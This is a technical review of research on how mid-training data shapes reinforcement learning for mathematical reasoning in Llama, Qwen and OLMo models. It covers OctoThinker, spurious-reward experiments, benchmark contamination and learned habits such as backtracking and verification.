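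To build MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct grade a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in studying mathematics. They trained a small, fast classifier on the grades, used it to select pages, and had the same Llama model rewrite them. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the collection by a team that develops open Japanese language models and used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in place of Llama for licensing reasons. The team tested the rebuilt collection along with four other data changes by continuing to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model on about 210 billion tokens in each of eight configurations. The rebuilt collection was the only change with a clear benefit on one of their two test suites (p = 0.025), and no change had a clear benefit on the other. The method therefore seems to produce useful text with a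 different rewriting model, but the team used no reinforcement learning in this test.

### Adding worked solutions

Wang and colleagues next replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and answers. One mixture used MegaMath-QA, whose short chains of thought go straight to the answer, and the other used OpenR1-Math-220K, whose long ones include checking and changes of approach. Both mixtures raised the base model's scores only slightly.

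After reinforcement learning, the short solutions gave no improvement over web text alone. The long ones gave a large improvement, but training became unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and sharp increases in length. The models with long solutions also had a higher length limit, so the data was not the only difference.

The short solutions in MegaMath-QA did not help, even though they have the same question-and-answer form as the reinforcement learning data. Wang and colleagues think this is because MegaMath-QA came from ordinary web pages and differed too much from the test questions.

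The next experiments devoted 1% of each mixture, about 200 million tokens, to general instructions and conversations. With the short solutions, the model trained on instructions began to outperform the one trained without them after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and its answers lengthened more smoothly. With the long solutions, the benefit appeared after about 150 steps, but accuracy still fell later and answer length still rose sharply. A study that stopped at 100 steps would have missed the benefit in both cases.

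Because changing the data had not stopped the collapse, Wang and colleagues changed the reinforcement learning. They replaced the short prompt with one that describes a conversation, asks the assistant to think before answering, and says where to put the final answer. Responses then lengthened more gradually, but accuracy still declined late in training. Next they raised the limit on response length in stages, from 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps to 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400. With this schedule, the model trained stably for all 400 steps and improved across the benchmarks.

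These changes make the long-solution results harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues adjusted the recipe until it worked with one kind of data, so the final accuracy reflects both the data and a recipe fitted to it. A low length limit early in training might have helped the original Llama too, since it would have cut off the repetition sooner. The new prompt alone would probably not have been enough, because it closely resembles the one Liu and colleagues used when their Llama finished at 10.0%. The comparison of web texts avoids this problem because it used the original prompt and a single length limit.

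The growth in answer length is also weak evidence of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues took a Llama model already trained on mathematics and applied GRPO, both in its ordinary form and with its length bias removed. Length and accuracy rose together with ordinary GRPO, but most of the growth in length disappeared without the bias.

### Longer mid-training

To test the effect of the amount of mid-training data, Wang and colleagues mid-trained Llama-3.2-3B on 100 billion tokens of MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max and saved copies after 20, 70 and 100 billion. Before reinforcement learning, the 70 and 100 billion copies scored about the same, well ahead of the 20 billion copy. After reinforcement learning, scores rose with each increase in mid-training tokens, including from 70 to 100 billion.

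That last step comes close to the test needed for the gain claim, because two models with about the same starting score went through the same reinforcement learning and finished with different scores. A developer who watched only the base model's test scores might have stopped mid-training at 70 billion tokens and lost some of the later benefit.

One possible reason is that the longer training made rare successes on hard problems more frequent, a change that would barely show up in a test with one answer per problem. Pass@16 on the training questions could have shown whether this happened, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

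The comparison is also weak because all three copies came from a single run with a falling learning rate. If Wang and colleagues kept their usual cosine settings, the rate was about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 20 billion tokens, 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ at 70 billion and 0.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 100 billion. Only the last copy had therefore finished annealing, which can change a model by itself. They could have separated this effect from that of the extra tokens by continuing from each copy with its own short annealing phase. They also report no repeated runs with different seeds, so we don't know how much of the difference between 70 and 100 billion tokens is due to chance.

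### The full OctoThinker recipe

Wang and colleagues then combined these findings in a two-stage recipe and applied it to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The first stage trains the models on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. The data is 72.5% MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, 10% general web text, 5% questions and answers, and 12.5% mathematical code and mixtures of text and code.

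The second stage trains on 20 billion tokens while the learning rate falls to a tenth of its value. According to Wang and colleagues, a falling rate strengthens the effect of newly added data, so a fairly short stage can shift the model's behaviour. They ran this stage three times from the same starting point to produce three branches.

| Share of second-stage text (%) | Long | Hybrid | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
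| MegaMath-Web-Pro | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Instructions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| General web text | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Long solutions | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Other questions and answers | 0 | 20 | 30 |

Wang and colleagues chose the 30% share of questions and answers after smaller experiments on the 3-billion-parameter model. Starting from the model at the end of the first stage, they trained on 10 billion tokens with 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the text from one of three question-and-answer collections, then ran reinforcement learning on each result. Larger shares generally helped, but the benefit levelled off beyond 30%, which they attributed to repetition and a lack of variety. That explanation is consistent with the size of OpenR1-Math-220K, which has only about 1 billion tokens, so a 40% share would go through it almost four times.

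The OpenR1-Math-220K and OpenMathInstruct-2 collections worked better than MegaMath-QA, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the two collections' similarity to the tests. OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, derives from datasets such as GSM8K and MATH, both of which also supply test questions for the study. The benefit is legitimate if it comes from practice on similar problems rather than from leaked test questions. Zhou and colleagues removed MegaMath documents that shared an exact run of 13 words or word pieces with any of 12 benchmarks. Wang and colleagues describe no such check for the collections they added.

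Mid-training improved the base models at every size. The scores below were measured before any reinforcement learning and are averages over GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench (olympiad-level problems) and AMC23 (an American school competition).

| Parameters | Original Llama | After first stage | Long | Hybrid | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.3 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| 3 billion | 10.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 25.5 |
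| 8 billion | 21.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 33.3 |

Most of the improvement over the original Llama came from the first stage, which added 11.1 points in the 3-billion-parameter model. The second stage added another 1.8 to 5.6 points, depending on the branch.

The long branch had the lowest base score of the three branches at every size. After reinforcement learning, it was the best at 3 billion parameters, with its largest lead on the harder benchmarks, but it stayed slightly behind at 1 billion.

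The testing method may explain part of this reversal. Wang and colleagues included several solved examples in the prompt when they tested most base models, but none when they tested the models after reinforcement learning. If the examples had short solutions, they may have steered the long branch away from the style it had just learned and lowered its starting score.

Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models. For the 8-billion-parameter models, they report only base scores. The main comparison, shown here on MATH500, is at 3 billion parameters.

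| Model | Before RL | After RL | RL gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| OctoThinker-Long-3B | 25.8 | 65.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.2 | 66.4 | 28.2 |

OctoThinker finished 55.2 points above the original Llama. It was already 18.4 points ahead before reinforcement learning, so about two-thirds of the final difference appeared during training with reinforcement learning. That training cut Llama's error rate by only 3%, compared with 53% for OctoThinker and 46% for Qwen. With 500 questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the final 1.2-point gap between OctoThinker and Qwen could easily be due to chance.

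The OctoThinker result is strong evidence that nothing fixed in Llama, such as its architecture, kept it from learning through reinforcement. OctoThinker has the same architecture as Llama-3.2-3B, and mid-training on different text was enough to bring it level with Qwen. We can't infer from this what Qwen's developers did, because two different data mixtures could lead to similar scores. The comparison is also uneven, because OctoThinker was trained on 220 billion extra tokens aimed at mathematics and Qwen was not. The same mid-training might have put Qwen ahead.

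The scores also don't show whether reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on those it could already solve. Wang, Zhou and colleagues plotted pass@k for OctoThinker and Llama before and after reinforcement learning in an earlier progress report, *OctoThinker Revisiting Mid Training In the Era of RL Scaling*. The later paper omits that chart and reports only accuracy, which does not directly answer this question.

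### The problem of distilled traces

The long solutions in OctoThinker's training data are distilled traces. DeepSeek-R1, which had already gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, wrote those in OpenR1-Math-220K, and the long branch's other source of long solutions was also distilled from DeepSeek's models. When OctoThinker checks its work or changes its approach, it may be using habits that DeepSeek's models developed through reinforcement learning and that it learned to copy in mid-training. It may then have had little left to discover during its own reinforcement learning.

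The amounts of text make this a serious concern. About 6 billion of the 20 billion tokens in the long branch's second stage were distilled solutions. With 128 questions per batch, 16 rollouts per question and the staged length limits, 400 steps of reinforcement learning would produce at most about 3.2 billion tokens. The model therefore imitated more reasoning text from DeepSeek than it could have written during reinforcement learning. A model also learns more per token from imitation than from a single score for a whole answer.

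Two results suggest that the traces are not the whole explanation. The short branch had no long traces, yet at 3 billion parameters Wang and colleagues found it only marginally behind the long branch after reinforcement learning. In the first comparison, the models mid-trained on MegaMath web text had no added solutions but gained far more than the one mid-trained on FineMath-4plus.

These models did learn from text written by stronger models, though, and some of the text that helped Llama catch up with Qwen came from a Qwen model. MegaMath-QA, which is in the first stage of every OctoThinker branch, includes solutions that Zhou and colleagues refined with Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Llama models also rewrote the web pages.

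The argument for mid-training can still hold despite this. The text a model trains on before reinforcement learning can affect what reinforcement learning does, even if a stronger model wrote that text. The experiments give weaker support to the idea that a developer could get the same result without a stronger model to copy. For future work, Wang and colleagues want to build models suited to reinforcement learning without distilling from strong reasoning models.

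The OctoThinker team also plans to separate the format of the questions and answers from their content. In the current experiments the two change together, because the long solutions differ from the short ones in source and questions as well as in length and style. A better test would use the same questions with long and short solutions from the same model, and keep the length limit and prompt the same during reinforcement learning.

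Other groups could run some of the missing comparisons without repeating the mid-training. Hugging Face hosts the model mid-trained on 100 billion tokens and several of those mid-trained on 20 billion, including the ones trained on long and short solutions. Researchers could repeat the reinforcement learning on these models with several seeds, give every model the same staged length limits, and measure pass@k before and after. The results would still cover only Llama-3.2-3B and mathematics, although Runwal and colleagues have since tested mid-training on other model families.

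## Gains from meaningless rewards and leaked test questions

The mid-trained Llama finished about level with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, but Qwen is a useful target only if its score measures something it learned. Two papers from the summer of 2025 gave reasons to doubt this for larger Qwen2.5 models. In one, training with rewards unrelated to the correct answer raised Qwen's score. The other found that Qwen could complete many test questions from memory.

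### Training on a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per question. They varied only the rule for giving rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH500, and the gains below are after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the stored correct answer | 29.1 |
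| Majority vote | the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The gain from rewarding wrong answers is easier to explain than the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the model still gets credit for mostly sound reasoning. The checker also has to find a final answer before it can compare it, so this reward partly works as a format reward.

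Random rewards have neither benefit. A model that is often right will collect many of its random rewards for correct answers, but this can't explain the gain, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Correct answers that receive no reward get a negative advantage, and on average the two effects cancel. The reward probability also made little difference. Shao and colleagues tried 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and each eventually added 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about one group in a batch of 64 questions contains any reward.

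Most other models responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B improved clearly under every reward except the random one. The two OLMo 2 models made significant gains only with correct rewards, and the Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under spurious rewards.

### A starting score that was too low

Part of the 21.4-point gain comes from a low starting score. Shao and colleagues measured the initial 49.4% with Qwen's official prompt, which suits the model badly. With no training, the *SimpleRL-Zoo* prompt gave 63.2%, and a block of meaningless Latin placeholder text gave 68.8%. The placeholder text therefore added 19.4 points, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards.

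Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found that most of the apparent gain only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it already had without a chat template. In a critique of such results, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few solved examples. The third Llama version in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* had the same problem.

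Correct rewards still raised Qwen's score to 78.5%, well above its score with any of these prompts, so it did learn something from those rewards. The low baseline also doesn't explain how rewards assigned by coin toss could undo the harm done by a bad prompt.

### Solutions written as Python

Shao and colleagues looked for the answer in what Qwen wrote. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 answers contained Python code, although it had no means of running any. It wrote a program and then predicted the program's output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, and answers in ordinary prose were right 28.0% of the time. (One of their tables gives 35.0% for prose, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

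Training made the code more common. Under most rewards, its frequency reached about 90% within 15 steps, and under random rewards it rose more slowly, to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, which accounts for roughly half of the random-reward gain. In Shao and colleagues' own breakdown, a similar share of the improvement, 58% averaged over the rewards, came from questions on which the model switched from prose to code. With correct rewards, the code became more frequent at first, then less frequent as the model got better at solving problems in prose.

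They also changed the style directly by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points with no training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6 and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92% of its answers but was more accurate when it didn't use code. Making a model's frequent style more frequent helps only if the model is more accurate with that style, which may be why the same reward helped some models and harmed others.

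Code can explain only part of the gains, though. Shao and colleagues repeated the training but withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. As they had predicted, the format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH500. Rewarding answers that did not repeat themselves also improved the model, so it had more than one useful behavior that training could strengthen.

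### How clipping could favour common answers

A random reward has an average advantage of zero, so without clipping the average update is zero too. Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO's clipping term makes the average update nonzero. In their runs, the model wrote 1,024 answers at a time and was then trained on them in eight steps of 128 answers each. By the second step, the model differed slightly from the one that wrote the answers, so clipping could take effect.

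Recall that ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and that ε was 0.2. Averaged over the coin tosses, the update has three cases:

- If ρ is above 1.2, answers with a positive advantage no longer affect the token, but answers with a negative advantage still lower its probability. The net push is downwards.
- If ρ is below 0.8, the reverse holds, and the net push is upwards.
- In between, the pushes cancel.

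Clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back whenever it drifts far from its old value, but it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. If a token starts at 0.85, the downward push would begin only above 1.02, which is impossible, so its probability can rise freely and clipping corrects it only when it falls below 0.68. If a token starts at 0.02, the downward push begins as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Over many steps, this should make the model more likely to write what it already tended to write.

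Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. The average probability of the model's tokens stayed roughly level and random rewards gave no reliable gain, which fits the theory. But some unclipped runs still reached high scores, depending on the seed. Two of the three methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so we would expect the model to change less in those runs whether or not clipping causes the gains. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. They proposed the clipping bias as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

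*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward programs, that paper finds the clipping bias too small to act as a training signal and reports gains from random rewards in models other than Qwen. It attributes these gains to the model's strength. A model that is usually right writes few wrong answers, so a random reward has fewer chances to reinforce one.

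Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of the sampled answers is enough to explain the gains. They took two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. When the answers came from the later version, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The difference must therefore come partly from the model being trained. These averages are fragile, however, because each condition had 16 runs, and a single run that rose from 13.5% to 80.0% accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points.

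Even if clipping does push the model toward text it was already likely to write, that text could be code, a memorised answer, or something else. Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism and argue that in Qwen's case it brings out memorised answers.

### Completing a question from its first words

Wu and colleagues gave models the beginning of a test question and let them continue. One MATH500 question is to count the integers n above 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the first few words, which come before any mention of 2²⁴ or powers, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

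The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose questions were new, the figures were 2.0% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama.

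This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH500. Predictable wording is a poor alternative explanation, because Llama would then have completed more of the questions too. Models can guess some endings when the missing part is short. Given the first 80% of each question, Llama completed 10% of AIME 2025, which it cannot have seen, so the results at 60% are more convincing. A test's age alone doesn't explain the effect, since MinervaMath dates from 2022 and Qwen could complete almost none of it.

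Outsiders can't settle the matter by searching the training text, because Alibaba releases Qwen's weights but not the text. It has disclosed broad categories of data, such as those for Qwen3's second training stage, and amounts. Wu and colleagues cite up to 36 trillion tokens of pretraining text for the Qwen family. Researchers have inferred what the text contains from how the models behave. Wu and colleagues think it included benchmark questions with official solutions, which came in with pages from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Shao and colleagues suspect it contained many solutions that use code to help with the reasoning, and Liu and colleagues suspected it contained questions joined to their answers.

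OctoThinker's target for Llama was the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B. The general-purpose 7B Qwen model completed far fewer MATH500 questions than the mathematical one. The 3B model may have memorised fewer still, since small models usually retain less, but its score could include some recall, which would make the score a poor measure of reasoning. This wouldn't cast doubt on Llama's own improvement. Whether that improvement is reliable depends on whether OctoThinker's mid-training data contained test questions.

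### Newly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues then tried random rewards on problems that Qwen could not have memorised. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from the integers 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They used 700 problems with five steps of calculation for training and another 300 for testing, and did the same with ten-step problems.

The results are often long decimals, so a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. Wu and colleagues replaced it with partial credit. For a model's answer a and a true result b, the reward for correctness is

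r = 1 − 0.5 × min( |a − b|, 1 ) − 0.5 × min( |a − b| / |b|, 1 )

plus a tiny constant in the last denominator to avoid division by zero. If the true result is 200, an answer of 200.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 210 earns about 0.48.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily, and its average test reward eventually exceeded the untrained model's best-of-16 score, which counts the best of 16 attempts per problem. Random rewards gave small, unstable improvements on five-step problems, and these largely disappeared on ten-step ones. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward, performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also did better with correct rewards than with spurious ones, but it never exceeded its own best-of-16 score from before training.

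So Qwen can learn a good deal from informative rewards on problems it has never seen, which means leaked test questions do not explain all of its response to reinforcement learning.

Wu and colleagues go further and say that the experiment rules out strong mathematical ability as the cause of the random-reward gains and suggests contamination instead.

The experiment only partly supports this conclusion, because long arithmetic differs from MATH500 in more ways than being new. The favoured-style explanation can also account for a failure on these problems, because they already ask for step-by-step evaluation, and writing Python may not help much when the model has to work out every decimal itself. Counting how often the model wrote code during these runs would help decide between the two explanations.

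They also measured the overlap in word sequences between each model's answers before and after training on random rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.60 on MATH500 and about 0.25 on the new arithmetic problems. Wu and colleagues take the higher overlap as a sign of recall, but a model that keeps using the same familiar method would also produce a high overlap.

### The random-reward control in Olmo 3

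*Olmo 3* (2025) reports using random rewards to check the training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, for leaked test questions. The developers trained the base model on their usual reinforcement learning questions but gave each answer a random reward of 0 or 1. Scores did not rise, which they say suggests that they had removed test questions from the training text.

The result is some evidence that the model's training data was clean. If the model had memorised many of the answers, and random rewards bring out memorised answers, its scores should have risen as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's did. But random rewards don't always have this effect, even on a contaminated model. Wu and colleagues found only marginal gains when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which shares its pretraining with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Instruct model's developers had already tuned it on the chat template, so it had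 less performance to recover.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that random rewards fail to raise the scores of 95% of clean models and 60% of contaminated ones. If a model's score doesn't rise, the odds that its data is clean would then go up by a factor of 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. A 50% probability of clean data would become about 61%. Results also vary between seeds, so a single run is even weaker evidence. Olmo's training text is public, so searching it for the test questions would give better evidence.

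A gain under spurious rewards does not prove contamination either. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for wrong answers and found substantial gains, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B stayed low. It treats this pattern as strong initial evidence that Qwen3-8B had seen the test questions. But a useful style that Qwen has and the other two lack would produce the same pattern, and the paper's completion tests found weaker signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

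Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards without an obvious leak of test questions. They generated new word problems in the style of GSM8K and used them to train several checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B with reinforcement learning. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining scored 2.5% before this training. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points. Olmo 3 7B also made large gains from random rewards late in its mid-training, so the null result in the Olmo 3 control may not extend to other problems.

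This is direct evidence that a model's response to reinforcement learning can change around the start of mid-training, but the result is unstable. Half of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average reached 59% or more, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints. At one checkpoint, random rewards lowered the score by 11.8 points on average. OLMo 2's mid-training combined new data with a falling learning rate, so the data may not be the only cause.

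### Telling recall from style

Leaked answers and a favoured style both come from training text that precedes reinforcement learning, but only the style concerns how a model reasons. A developer who wants a model to solve new problems can therefore learn from a data mixture that teaches a useful style, but not from one that contains the test. The two explanations differ most clearly in how they predict random-reward training will affect results on new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones.

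| Explanation | Old questions | Old questions, style blocked | New questions | New questions, style blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | gain | gain | no gain | no gain |
| Favoured style | gain | no gain | gain | no gain |

The closest existing comparison for Qwen supports leaked answers as the explanation for these gains. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but on AIME 2025 all rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This is only moderate evidence, because each competition has just 30 questions and the two sets may differ in difficulty or in the methods that suit them.

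Other results favour style as the explanation. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when they change the numbers in familiar questions, which a model that recalled only final answers could not do. Mao and colleagues trained a mid-training checkpoint of OLMo 2 on prompts in which random tokens replaced the questions. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The training prompts contained no questions whose answers the model could have recalled, so the successful runs must have strengthened some more general way of responding.

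In Qwen, both explanations may apply to the same answer. When Shao and colleagues retold familiar problems as different stories, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped writing code. Wu and colleagues found valid Python in some of the solutions Qwen wrote after completing a truncated question. The code may therefore come partly from a habit that works on new problems and partly from particular solutions in the training text. *Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Running all four conditions in the table on one Qwen model, with several seeds, would do much to settle it.

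## Checking and backtracking as habits learned before reward

Writing Python helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B because the model was more accurate when it did so. Other habits could matter in the same way, and researchers have paid most attention to checking results and abandoning failing approaches. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a base model improves under reinforcement learning if it already does these things some of the time. This follows from the sampling argument, since a model that never checks its work gives the algorithm no checking to reinforce.

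### Four habits in a number game

Gandhi and colleagues tested their idea on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires planning and search but little mathematical knowledge, so differences in what two models know should matter less than on MATH500. The table defines the four habits they studied, with invented examples from this game.

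| Habit | What the model writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | a comparison of a result with what the problem requires | "(30 − 25 + 4) × 3 is 27, not 32." |
| Backtracking | a decision to drop one approach and try another | "Multiplying by 3 isn't working, so I'll go back and multiply by 4." |
| Subgoal setting | an intermediate step to aim for | "First I'll get a small number from 30 and 25." |
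| Backward chaining | reasoning from the target towards the given numbers | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3." |

The categories overlap, since the last example also sets a subgoal. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count how often each habit appeared in a model's answers.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in the same way, using PPO with four rollouts per game for 250 steps. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. At around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

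Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout. Even before training, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has over 20 times as many parameters, so larger models don't necessarily show these habits more often.

Late in training, Qwen wrote fewer of its checks in words. Earlier it had produced remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but now it simply listed attempts until one reached the target. A count of checking phrases would show a decline in verification, although the search still depended on comparing each attempt with the target.

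### Priming Llama with the habits

Qwen and Llama differ in all of their earlier training, so comparing them can't show that the habits caused the difference. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the habits directly by "priming" the models, which means fine-tuning them briefly on examples before reinforcement learning. Each priming set contained 1,000 solutions to Countdown games written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic. One set used only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other habit, and one used all four habits. For each set, the instructions to Claude ruled out any other habit.

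With this priming, Llama improved substantially under reinforcement learning and matched or exceeded the unprimed Qwen. When Llama was primed with all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent and subgoal setting and backward chaining less frequent. But the latter two each lasted through training when paired only with backtracking. Since all five priming sets included backtracking, the experiment doesn't show whether another habit alone, such as verification, would have been enough.

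Two control sets tested whether the models just needed longer answers. One had an empty reasoning section, and the other filled that section with meaningless placeholder tokens, matching the length of the solutions with all four habits. Llama reached only about 30–35% after priming with either set, so extra length alone did not help. Priming with empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the habits during reinforcement learning.

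Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama with solutions in which Claude used all four habits but got every answer wrong. Llama did as well as it did after priming with correct solutions, so it can't have needed correct Countdown answers to copy.

These controls cannot isolate the effect of the habits, because an empty solution also removes the arithmetic and the practice at the game. A better control would keep the worked solution and remove only the habit. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for backtracking in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*. They used a search program to write Countdown solutions, each with a chosen number of wrong turns and recoveries. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The final accuracies, in percent, are as follows.

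| Backtracks per solution | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.6 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| 1 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 48.2 | 60.8 | 57.7 |
| 3 | 44.4 | 32.4 | 31.4 |

Training on solutions with one backtrack each raised every model's final score by more than 20 points. Length again doesn't explain the gain well, because solutions with two or three backtracks were even longer and worked less well. The gap between Llama and Qwen almost disappeared when both had trained on solutions without backtracks. This fits with how empty priming harmed Qwen, and suggests that a fairly small amount of fine-tuning can remove an advantage gained in pretraining.

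The best number of backtracks depended on the task. All three models did best with none on Arc-1D, where the model infers a rule that transforms a row of cells, and with five or ten on Sudoku. Some of the Sudoku results seem to reflect unstable training, though, since Qwen2.5-3B scored 28.9% with five backtracks but 0.0% with one or ten.

### Mathematical text with the habits added

Priming on Countdown solutions teaches the game along with the habits. Gandhi and colleagues therefore asked whether general mathematical text could prepare Llama equally well. They first had Qwen2.5-32B label 200,000 documents for these habits, sampled randomly from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. The habits were uncommon, especially verification and backtracking, probably because people tend to leave failed attempts out of the solutions they publish.

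They then made two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one from documents that showed the habits and one from documents that showed almost none. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a passage of first-person thinking and an answer. They continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on one set or the other, then applied reinforcement learning on Countdown.

The Llama trained on the habit-rich set ended up performing about as well as Qwen and kept using the habits throughout. The Llama trained on the other set improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama.

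This experiment comes closest of all of theirs to testing mid-training. The two models had the same origin and were trained on the same amount of text in the same format, rewritten by the same larger model, so none of these can explain the difference. The text came to only 8.3 million tokens, whereas OctoThinker's main comparisons used 20 billion, about 2,400 times as many. However, Countdown is a narrow game, and harder mathematics also takes knowledge that so little text could hardly supply.

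According to their appendix, Gandhi and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B to include the habits when it rewrote the habit-rich documents, but gave no such instruction for the comparison set. Yet they describe the rewriting as preserving whatever habits the documents already had. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of selecting habit-rich documents from the effect of a stronger model adding habits to them. We don't know whether a developer could get the same benefit by only filtering web pages, which takes much less compute than rewriting them. A third set, with the habit-rich documents rewritten under the neutral instructions, would have separated the two effects.

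Documents that show people checking and backtracking may also differ from other documents in subject. They are more likely to be worked problems or discussions than lists of definitions, and Llama may have benefited from these differences too.

### Whether the habits cause the improvement

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits help cause improvement under reinforcement learning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) repeats this conclusion but also finds "contrasting views" on whether reflection helps. The main objection is that the habits may accompany good reasoning without producing it. A model trained on careful solutions could learn both to reason better and to write "let me check", and perhaps only the better reasoning raises its score.

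The best evidence for the objection comes from Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 answers from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, found the point where each answer first reached a result, and treated everything after it as reflection. Over 90% of the reflections left the result unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

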